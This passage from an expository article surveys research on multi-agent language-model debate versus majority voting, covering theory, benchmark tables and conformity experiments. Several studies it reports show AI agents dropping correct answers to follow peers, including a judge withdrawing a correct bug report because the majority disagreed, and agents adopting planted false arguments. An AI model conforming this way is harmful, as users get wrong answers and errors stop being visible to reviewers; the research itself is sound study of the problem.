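| 20 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.006 | 0.5 |

Disagreement is certain to disappear, but accuracy doesn't change on average. If real debates worked like this, the between-agent term would be the part that discussion reduces, but reducing it would not improve the answers on average.

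The result changes if one agent holds its belief more firmly than the other. Suppose the first agent has 90 counts for the right answer and 10 for the wrong one, while the second still has 1 and 9. After one round, their expected beliefs in the right answer are 0.89 and 0.17, and the average has risen from 0.50 to 0.53 because the second agent moves further. If the agent that is usually wrong has the 100 counts instead, the average falls by the same amount. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) builds on this kind of asymmetry by having agents attach confidence scores to their answers. If confidence correlates with correctness, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

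### Seven benchmarks

The main experiments used five copies of either Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for Qwen. The debate column is for two rounds in which every agent read every other agent's messages. This set-up had the best average result of the nine debate set-ups.

| Benchmark | Questions | One agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
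| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 300 | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 126 | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 300 | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| HH-RLHF (which text people preferred) | 300 | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

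Voting had the higher average, but its lead comes entirely from the first two rows. Debate won four of the other five benchmarks, most by tiny margins, and tied the fifth. Its win on formal logic amounts to two questions, and another table in the paper gives debate 52.4% there, which would make it a loss. So for this model, the evidence favors voting only on calculation. With Llama, voting did better on a wider range of benchmarks. It averaged 72.4%, against 69.9% for the best debate, and beat the two-round debate in the table's format on five of the seven benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within a percentage point of voting on all four benchmarks tested.

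The comparison was generous to debate. A vote among five agents takes five responses, and a two-round debate takes fifteen.

Some earlier findings that debate beats voting may result from how researchers extracted the answers. Choi and colleagues told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format so that a program could find it, and voting scored higher than debate on GSM8K. When they instead used the extraction rule from an earlier debate study, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%.

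They also checked the theorem directly, by tracking the average accuracy of the five agents before any vote. They describe the curves as essentially flat, and for Qwen this is true of medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. But on formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% after round 1 to 40.5% after round 5. Under a martingale, accuracy can rise or fall on a single question, but over 126 questions these changes should mostly cancel out, with a standard deviation of at most about 4.5 points. A fall of 9 points is hard to reconcile with that. Arithmetic fits the theorem even less well. The published figures appear to start after the first exchange, when average accuracy was 54.0%, while a single agent without debate got 81.4%. If so, reading other agents' solutions made the answers much less accurate, whereas the theorem predicts no change on average.

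In another check, which repeated single rounds of a formal logic debate five times each, accuracy before and after a round never differed by more than 2.3 points. Agents in this debate read only some of the other agents' messages, a case the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could gain if agents kept their right answers, using the answer key to freeze any agent as soon as it answered correctly. After five rounds in which all agents read one another, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above voting. They treat this as an upper bound on what a bias towards right answers could achieve, but the bound is loose. An agent that guesses among four options and may stop only when it is right will succeed 82% of the time within six attempts, without learning anything from other agents. Two rules that need no answer key each brought two-round debate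 to about 76.3%, just below a plain vote. Under one, an agent kept its answer if the majority agreed with it. Under the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time.

### When a message is evidence

The theorem depends on the assumption that a message is only a vote, drawn from the sender's current belief and otherwise unconnected to the truth. An agent therefore can't notice that one solution contains an arithmetic slip and another doesn't. Choi and colleagues call the update Bayesian, but a Bayesian who knew that the other agents were copies with the same belief wouldn't update at all, because their answers are random draws from a distribution the agent already has. In the example with three copies, belief moves to 3/8 or 6/8 because the agents treat these random draws as evidence.

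Later rounds repeat the mistake, since the new answers partly reflect answers the agents have already counted. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) calls this double counting "data incest".

A Bayesian who receives real evidence does better than a martingale. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the answer that is in fact right, and $Q$ the probability after reading a message $m$. By Bayes' rule, $P(m\mid\text{right})=P(m)\,Q/p$, so when that answer is right, the expected value of $Q$ is

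$$\sum_m P(m\mid\text{right})\,Q=\frac1p\sum_m P(m)\,Q^2=\frac{E[Q^2]}{p}=p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{p}.$$

This is larger than $p$ unless the message can't change the agent's mind at all. Hart and Rinott (2020) prove a stronger version in *Posterior Probabilities* and remark that even this simple consequence seems little known.

Suppose an agent gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, then reads a message from a peer that is right 80% of the time, independently of the agent. A message for A raises the agent's belief in A to 0.86, and a message for B lowers it to 0.27. If A is right, the peer sends a message for A 80% of the time, so the agent's expected belief in A rises from 0.60 to 0.74. If B is right, the agent's expected belief in B rises from 0.40 to 0.61.

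From the agent's point of view, its belief is still a martingale, as in the tests of Falck and colleagues, so the belief it expects to hold after the message equals its current one. It expects a message for A 56% of the time, which would raise its belief in A to 0.86, and otherwise its belief would fall to 0.27. The average is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 = 0.6, its current belief. This doesn't conflict with what an examiner with an answer key would calculate, because the agent averages over both possible truths and the examiner doesn't. A Bayesian can therefore expect to learn from a message without expecting its belief to move, on average, toward either answer.

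The derivation assumes that the agent knows how reliable the message is. If the agent trusts the peer as much as before but the peer is right only half the time, its expected belief in A when A is right falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

Some versions of the counting model add counts that can favour the right answer. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), an agent adds counts from its private critique of the discussion as well as counts for the answers it reads. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds counts for how well each answer survives checking. In both, belief in the right answer rises if that answer's share of the extra counts is larger than the agent's current belief in it. If the three copies above each add two extra counts, their expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.63 when 1.5 of the two go to that answer, and falls to 0.58 when only one does.

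Zhao and colleagues then tested whether models respond to the content of an argument. For two small models, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, they took saved debates in which some first answers were right and others wrong. They removed every stated answer from one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, cut the two to equal length, and showed an agent one or the other. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the agent favoured the right answer more after seeing correct reasoning than after seeing incorrect reasoning. The difference in log odds ranged from 2.0 to 5.5, which means the odds were at least 7 times higher if the logarithms are natural. This is good evidence against treating messages as bare votes, at least for these models.

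Another of their results is weaker evidence. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 65.5% when three short messages supported the right answer. But an agent that simply follows its peers would also improve, and three messages for a wrong answer might have lowered accuracy just as much.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents Choi and colleagues' theorem alongside another that seems to contradict it. According to the second theorem, expected accuracy in the next round is higher if one of the current responses fits the true concept well than if none does. Both theorems can be true, because the second only compares two possible panels. It doesn't imply that accuracy rises from one round to the next, or that debate beats a vote.

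### What copies can't tell one another

A general result of information theory appears to limit debate however well the agents weigh arguments. The data-processing inequality states that processing data can't add information about anything outside the data. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything available to one agent, and the messages $M$ are computed from $C$, then

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C).$$

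In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the inequality to argue that a single agent with the full context $C$ can do at least as well as a group that passes messages $M$. Their proof is that anyone who has $C$ can generate $M$ from it and then apply whatever rule the reader of $M$ would have used, so the best rule based on $C$ can't have a higher error rate than the best rule based on $M$.

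For a debate between copies without tools, the same reasoning goes as follows. Everything an agent writes depends on the question $x$, the weights $w$ and the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. The random numbers are unrelated to the right answer. So for a reader who could make full use of $x$ and $w$, a message $m$ adds nothing:

$$I(Y;m\mid x,w)=0.$$

This limit holds after any number of rounds. It doesn't apply to a different model, a retrieved document or a tool's output about the outside world, because none of these is computed from $x$ and $w$ alone.

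Other papers reach similar conclusions for particular settings. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that a debate between Bayesian agents yields at most a "garbling", a noisier or less detailed version, of what they would know if they pooled their private information. Agents with no private information have nothing to pool. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examines panels of three GPT-5.5 agents that judge whether a text is supported by its sources. Such agents can point out details in the shared material and average out noise, but they can't supply a missing source. Apparent progress in a later round may only reflect a shifted threshold for saying "supported" on the same evidence.

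In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) applies the inequality from one round to the next and concludes that the link between the evidence and the agents' replies can only weaken. In one form of debate about scientific claims, accuracy stayed at 88% of its original level, while a score for how well the evidence supported the replies dropped by 43%. But the proof requires each round to depend only on the previous round's output. It doesn't apply to debates like Choi and colleagues', where the prompt repeats the question in every round and so keeps its contents available to the agents.

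A more basic reason for caution about the inequality is that, like Young's definitions, it describes an ideal reasoner, who would know the answer to a mathematics problem as soon as they knew the question. Neither a flawless proof nor a page of nonsense would give such a reasoner any information about the answer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory fails here because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, yet gained almost no information by the usual measures. They show that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power.

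So the inequality rules out getting new facts from a copy, but it doesn't rule out getting help with recalling a fact or correcting a calculation. That help comes from extra computation, which an engineer could also add by drawing more answers for a vote or by letting one agent think for longer.

Tran and Kiela's inequality also assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. To test what happens when it can't, they replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. With 30% of tokens replaced, a single Qwen model did better than a chain of agents that passed partial results along, but at 70% the chain was clearly better, perhaps because its separate steps helped filter out the noise.

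### Debate and voting at equal cost

Extra computation could explain the gain, so a fair test has to give debate and voting the same amount. Researchers have matched the two methods in different ways, including by the number of answers, model calls or tokens.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting using the same number of answers. With 23 small models, it tested debates among three agents over three rounds against a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model. It found no detectable difference on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU (a collection of exam questions), but voting scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. On every benchmark, debate changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. But voting among nine separate answers removed at least as many errors. Teams of different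 models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model, which fits the idea that a different model has more to contribute than another copy.

Counting answers ignores the cost of reading. In Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, an agent's reading and reasoning have to fit into one window of tokens. If the window is $W$, the question takes $q$ tokens and each peer's message takes $m$, an agent in a panel of $n$ has about

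$$W-q-(n-1)m$$

tokens left for reasoning. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question and messages of 300 tokens, each of five debaters has 600 tokens left. An agent that only votes has 1,800. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods at 980 combinations of window and panel size, across five open models and four tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap was largest for small windows and almost vanished for large ones.

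That last detail matters because many current models accept very long prompts. The result shows that debate is a poor use of tokens when they are scarce, but it is weaker evidence about debates where there is plenty of room. Nguyen and colleagues also mention that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order when each agent had its own context.

Tran and Kiela instead held the number of thinking tokens equal, and their main comparison was between debate and a single agent with the entire budget. The questions required finding and combining several facts. The table gives the average accuracy over two question sets and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the last column, several agents answered separately and a judge picked one of the answers.

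| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate won only at 100 tokens, where the models could hardly reason. It usually did better than having a judge choose among separate answers, so exchanging criticism had some value compared with splitting the budget among agents that never interact. That doesn't show that debate beats a vote, because the judge could wrongly pick a minority answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate was slightly ahead of the single agent at most budgets, although Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's reported token counts are only approximate.

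Another control, the no-peer second look, tests whether the benefit of later rounds depends on having peers. Each agent reconsiders its own answer without seeing anyone else's. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) used this control on 4,900 questions. A majority vote on the first answers was right 76.22% of the time, and a new vote was right 77.35% of the time after either a second look or a full debate. The majority was right only after debate on 107 questions and only after the second look on another 107. Debate used 57% more tokens than the second look.

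In the same experiment, the benefit of debate depended on the measure. On the 1,040 questions where the first answers differed, the accuracy of single agents rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after a second look and to 45.9% after a debate. Exchanging messages therefore helped the average agent but not the vote, presumably because many of the agents that improved were joining a majority that was already right. Qiao and colleagues scored single agents, so their results would have included such gains even if a vote had been just as good.

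*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also compared debate with having agents reconsider their answers alone. On a set of hard exam questions, agents working alone did at least as well as debaters for all three models tested.

### Debates that beat the vote

Debate does sometimes beat voting with the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred product properties that the listings didn't state directly. With ten calls each, two agents debating for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time and a majority vote 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer. The advantage depended on how the calls were divided, since five agents debating for two rounds also used ten calls but were right only 86.2% of the time, less often than the vote. Calls are an imperfect measure of computation, because a debater has more to read in each one.

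*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate and voting under the same compute limit and found that debate did slightly better on average. The average understates debate's effect on particular questions because many wins and losses cancelled out.

The largest margin for debate over voting comes from Zhao and colleagues. They compared a vote among 20 answers with a debate among four copies of a model, taking the majority answer after the third round. Debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3 4B, while the averages with OLMo 3 7B were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of the difference for Qwen came from 60 questions about moral scenarios, of which debate got 30 right and the vote 18. The margin averaged 0.8 points over the other seven columns of results. Zhao and colleagues also created a more varied group of voters by adding small random changes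 to the model's weights and selecting the versions that did best on practice questions with known answers. A vote among these versions got 70% on the moral questions and averaged 75.5% overall, which is higher than the plain debate. Some of debate's gain here was therefore available without exchanging messages, although choosing the voters required labelled questions.

Zhao and colleagues also explain exactly when a debate beats a vote on the same first answers. They sort questions into those where the first vote is right, those where it is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and those where no agent has it. For example, these groups might contain 70, 12 and 18 questions out of 100. If the debate corrects 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but gets 5 of the 70 wrong, it answers 6 + 1 − 5 = 2 more questions correctly than the vote. Debate has its best chance of being useful on the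 12, which they call *recoverable headroom*, because the vote gets them all wrong even though at least one agent has the right answer.

Debate can correct errors that voting can't only where agents give different answers. If three copies of a model answer 595, 560 and 560 to the treasure chest problem, a vote returns 560, but a debate could still recover the correct answer, 595. The copies have no disagreement in the formula's sense, even though their answers differ. In a homogeneous panel, then, any uncertainty is classed as irreducible under the formula, including on the questions where debate could correct an error that a vote couldn't.

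Debates also lose some of the right answers that agents start with. Zhao and colleagues gave 300 exam questions to several panels, one of which had four altered Qwen models. At first, that panel's majority was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The majority gained four points, but on at least 7.7% of the questions, an agent started with the right answer and no agent gave it at the end.

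## Why does disagreement disappear during a debate?

Agents in a debate can come to agree in several ways. An agent may find a mistake in its own solution after reading a better one. It may find the mistake only because the new prompt gave it a second chance to look. Or it may adopt the most popular answer without checking it. The disagreement term falls in all three cases, but an argument causes the change only in the first.

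*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) compares a debate with versions that leave out the reasons, the peers or both, to find out how much each contributes to the loss of disagreement.

### Seven judges and 600 programs

Shu asked seven language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, to judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct. Other models had written the programs to solve coding problems, and Shu determined the right verdicts by running each program on a full set of tests. The judges first decided alone, in a blind round. In each of three debate rounds, they then saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again.

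Shu dropped a program from all later rounds whenever a reply about it contained no readable verdict. This left 291 programs with seven verdicts in every round.

| | Blind round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Votes split 4–3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdicts changed since the last round | | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Majority right | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

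The judges ran at temperature zero, so we can treat each one as certain of its verdict. The within-agent spread is then zero, and the disagreement is the entropy of the vote. That entropy is 0.59 bits for a 6–1 split, 0.86 for 5–2 and 0.99 for 4–3. The average disagreement fell by at least 88% in the first debate round, whatever the mix of 6–1 and 5–2 splits. Nearly all the epistemic uncertainty was therefore gone after that round, by the formula that Qiao and colleagues use. But the majority had corrected only two of its 24 errors and made no new ones.

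Individual judges gained more accuracy than the majority vote did. The blind vote was split on 176 programs, and the majority was right on 160 of them, so most judges who joined the majority switched to the right verdict.

In the first exchange, 96.3% of the judges who changed their verdict adopted the majority view among their peers. A sensible judge outvoted by reliable colleagues should often switch, so this doesn't prove blind conformity.

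### How much agreement needs no messages

Shu therefore reran the first exchange under three other conditions, starting from the same blind verdicts. In the no-peer condition, judges took a second look without any input from peers. In the labels-only condition, they saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasons. In the random-label condition, they saw made-up verdicts unrelated to the program, each justified by a stock sentence. The table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition.

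| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous votes | Share of the full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| (Blind round) | 43.2% | |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| No peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons (full debate) | 93.9% | 100% |

Full debate produced 142 more unanimous votes than the blind round. The second look alone added 113, real verdicts added 17 more, and reasons added another 12. Adding reasons raised the share of unanimous votes by 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.1. The reasons therefore probably had some effect, but most of the agreement would have formed without them.

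Judges can come to agree without communicating if a second look removes careless mistakes. If each of seven judges independently departs from a common verdict 12% of the time, they will be unanimous on 41% of programs. If a second look cuts that rate to 2%, they will be unanimous on 87%. A modest change in individual verdicts can therefore greatly increase unanimity, and in each of Shu's conditions only about one verdict in nine changed. The second look may also have brought out a bias that the judges share, in which case they would agree more without being right more often.

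In terms of Young's acquisition classes, a panel given more computation but no messages could achieve most of this reduction in disagreement. Crediting all of it to discussion therefore overstates the effect of discussion.

The random-label condition was meant to test whether judges follow labels that carry no information. Shu concludes that they do, because 89.5% of the verdicts that changed moved to the majority shown. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges who tended to switch to "correct" on any second look would also appear to be following the labels. Each random label read "correct" with probability 0.82, to match how often the judges had given that verdict, so among six labels "correct" has the majority 92% of the time and "incorrect" 1% (the rest are ties). Better evidence of influence is that fewer votes were unanimous with random labels than with no labels, presumably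 because the labels pulled some judges away from a verdict they would otherwise have shared.

Messages between agents matter more in some panels than in Shu's. For *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. They compared debate with a version in which agents reconsidered their answers alone and another in which they read solutions to unrelated problems. The table shows how many agents gave the team's most common answer and how often that answer was right.

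| | Agreement, Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B | Agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 83.5% | 58.8% | 67.6% | 39.3% |
| No-peer second look | 73.0% | 61.0% | 46.5% | 41.0% |
| Unrelated solutions | 71.4% | 63.2% | 40.1% | 40.3% |

Reading one another's solutions clearly made these agents agree more, by 21 percentage points for Llama, but didn't make the team more accurate than working alone did. With Qwen, the team did significantly better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after a real debate. The unrelated solutions aren't pure noise, since they may have reminded the agents of useful arithmetic steps.

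### Errors that no longer stand out

An engineer can treat a split vote as a sign that an answer needs checking. In Shu's blind round, 16 of the majority's 24 errors were on split votes. After three rounds of debate, the majority made 22 errors, all on unanimous votes. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

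Even before the debate, a split vote was a weaker warning of error than "16 of 24" suggests. Split votes made up 60% of the blind round, so they would have contained about 60% of the errors even if splits and errors were unrelated. The majority was wrong on 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. A 4–3 split was a much better warning. Across all 600 blind votes, the majority was wrong on 35% of the 4–3 splits and 15% of the other votes. After debate, no 4–3 splits remained among the programs that could be followed to the end.

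Once disagreement disappears, an outside check can do less. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Replacing one vote can change a seven-judge decision only if the vote is 4–3. Shu tried this for each judge in turn. On the blind votes, it could correct the decisions on two programs, but on the votes from any later round it changed nothing. Two programs is a small number, but the result favors using such a check before the debate.

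Shu found the same pattern in a smaller study with 141 usable items from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. One debate round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and removed all ten 4–3 splits, but unanimous errors rose from one to seven. This study didn't repeat all the controls.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) also found more unanimous errors after debate in homogeneous panels. For each of three open models, three copies debated questions on knowledge, morals and safety, while other copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of.

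The main weakness of Shu's study is the loss of contested programs. Of the 277 programs that dropped out in the first debate round, 31% had split the judges 4–3, compared with 4% of those that remained. The blind majority was right on 71% of the dropped programs and 92% of the others. So the programs that debate could have helped most are largely missing, and the small change in accuracy may not hold for them. Most of the unreadable replies came from one judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6. Excluding that judge gave the same rise in agreement, but the analysis still covered only 298 of the 600 programs.

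The debate also left little room for argument. The excerpts were 400 characters, or a few sentences, and Shu capped each judge's reply at 400 tokens, so a careful argument might not have fitted. The full-debate prompt differed from the labels-only prompt in length as well as content, and Shu did not control for length. The 4.3 points therefore measure what these excerpts added, and longer arguments might add more.

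### Right answers lost to the group

Shu's judges started with a very accurate majority, so following it did little harm. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied panels whose members were often wrong. They combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten different panels of three. Each panel debated 100 questions from each of three collections for two rounds. The researchers repeated this five times and compared the majority vote before and after the debate.

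| | Panels that got worse | Panels that improved | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10 | 0 | 58.2% to 50.2% |
| MMLU | 7 | 3 | 40.0% to 28.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 | 6 | 82.6% to 75.8% |

Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error, but the large falls are not. The three largest falls were all in panels that mixed Llama with the weaker Mistral. Mixing didn't always hurt, since the panel with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU.

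More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong. The study had no control in which agents looked at a question again without seeing their peers' answers, so some of these changes may have come from reconsidering rather than from peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they merely looked again.

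A count of corruptions also depends on how many answers were right at the start. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and a debate corrupts 10% of those and corrects 30% of the rest, it produces 8 corruptions and 6 corrections. Accuracy falls even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to switch to the right answer as a right agent is to abandon it. Researchers need the rates of correction and corruption to find out which change agents are more likely to make.

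*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured these rates for four open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone and then saw only the answers of six invented peers, such as "I go with (B)". In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the same answer, either right or wrong.

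| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers corrupted (unanimous peers wrong) | 15.6% | 62.9% | 47.3 points |
| Wrong answers corrected (unanimous peers right) | 32.7% | 51.5% | 18.8 points |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, but they measure both effects from a mixed condition in which the right answer already has the most support. Corruption therefore starts lower and correction starts higher, which makes the rise in corruption look larger and the rise in correction look smaller. With unanimous peers, the share of the Qwen model's right answers that were corrupted rose from 4.1% to 95.5%, and the share of its wrong answers that were corrected rose from 55.6% to 98.2%. The model followed its peers almost every time in both directions, yet corruption rose about twice as much as correction because it started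 so much lower.

Across the four models, the final rates still differ by 11 points. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, and that an answer without reasoning doesn't help it work them out. Their results are stronger evidence that these models follow a unanimous group than that they follow it more readily when it is wrong.

Disagreement can also disappear without any change in accuracy. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of answers that had been wrong in a different way changed to match it. Two agents that started with different wrong answers would then give the same one, and epistemic uncertainty, as calculated by the formula, would fall.

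Asking the models to reason step by step reduced how often they gave up a correct answer when their peers all gave wrong ones, from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them correct wrong answers less often. The models seem to have become more likely to keep their first answers, right or wrong.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports a more favourable result with real peers, using panels of five GPT-4o agents. When at least one peer had the right answer and agents could read one another's reasoning, they corrected 40% of their wrong answers and abandoned 32% of their right ones. These figures are adjusted for how many peers had shared the agent's first answer. The larger problem was that agents often had no right answer to adopt. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer on a second look, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that had it.

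A single correct peer had little influence in this setting. When the researchers chose the four peers' answers, the agents were right 14% of the time with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three.

Models differ in how well they resist a wrong majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said about one another. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. When agents began in a wrong majority, those running Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role in 34.4% of cases and those running GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but those running the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Agents that began in a right majority kept the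 right role more than 97% of the time.

### Has the uncertainty been resolved?

The disagreement term can fall to zero while reducible, epistemic uncertainty remains. In Shu's panel, the term was zero for all 22 programs that the judges still got wrong, even though running the full set of tests would have corrected all 22 judgments.

The equation with the grounding term, which measures how far the panel's average is from the truth, shows what happened to the uncertainty. Suppose seven judges split 5–2, so the variance between them is 5/7 × 2/7 = 0.20. If the two dissenters join the majority, the variance falls to zero in both cases below.

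| | Grounding before | Grounding after | Average chance of error before | Average chance of error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 0.08 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The dissenters' errors disappear during a debate when the majority is right, but a majority vote would have overruled them anyway. When the majority is wrong, the disagreement turns into grounding error. This happened to at least 14 of the 16 split votes with a wrong majority in Shu's blind round.

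A defender of the epistemic reading can reply that agents sometimes converge for good reasons. Agents who switch because a peer's argument is sound have learned something, and agreement reached this way does resolve uncertainty. There is good evidence that this happens. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, small models responded to sound reasoning, and in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, single agents became more accurate on a second look. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), debate did better than a comparable vote when most of the agents had received false information, so a well-informed minority can sometimes prevail.

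The largest gains come from the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues' panels solved 17% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 69% afterwards. GPT-5 settled any tied votes, which may have helped, but the accuracy of individual agents also rose, from 35% to 77%. Another model rated the arguments, and agents that followed the highly rated ones reached the right answer more than 90% of the time. Those ratings may have depended on whether the arguments' conclusions were right, and the study had no second-look control. Even so, it is hard to explain gains this large by agents just following the majority, because the majority was usually wrong at the start.

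To find out when agents change their answers, Batra and colleagues stopped agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Among Qwen agents that would go on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those reconsidering alone. Much of these agents' written reasoning therefore came after the decision. The peers' arguments may still have caused the switch, since a model can process an argument while reading it, and the peers' reasoning had more influence than their bare answers.

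But persuasive reasons aren't always sound. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents kept 487 answers after a second look and after seeing only their peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer once they saw their peers' reasons. Of these changes, which are the study's clearest cases of persuasion, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

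The researchers also wrote messages supporting a wrong answer and tested them on cases chosen because agents seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when a peer only stated it, and 87% of the time when the peer gave a plausible but false argument for it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 20% and 37%, and for Qwen3-Plus 23% and 54%.

The difference from the logic puzzles may come from how easily an agent can check an argument. An agent can test a proposed solution to a puzzle against every statement in the prompt. It often can't check an answer this way when an exam question depends on a fact the agent lacks, so a false argument may look as good as a sound one.

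## Does early disagreement predict which answers a debate corrects?

Disagreement often vanishes during a debate, so engineers need to measure it at the start, when the agents have answered alone. If answers to disputed questions are wrong more often, early disagreement is enough to help decide which answers a person should check. It can help decide which questions to debate only if discussion corrects more errors on the disputed ones.

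Disagreement can be a good warning and a useless forecast. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that a debate corrects, and $k$ the share of right answers that it corrupts. The debate then changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,k.$$

Suppose 95% of first answers are right when agents agree and 50% are right when they disagree, so errors are ten times as common on disputed questions. Early disagreement predicts these errors equally well whether the debate then raises or lowers accuracy. If the debate corrects 30% of the wrong answers on disputed questions and makes 10% of the right ones wrong, accuracy on those questions rises by 10 percentage points. If it corrects 10% of the wrong answers and makes 20% of the right ones wrong, accuracy falls by 5 points.

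There is still some reason to expect early disagreement to predict which answers a debate corrects. Debate helps on the disputed questions whenever $r$ is larger than $k$, but on the agreed questions $r$ would have to be more than 19 times as large as $k$, because so many of those answers are already right and debate could make them wrong.

### Debating only disputed questions

Some systems already start a debate only when the first answers differ. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), two teams of agents solve optimization problems and debate only if one team's solution fails or the two solutions give different values.

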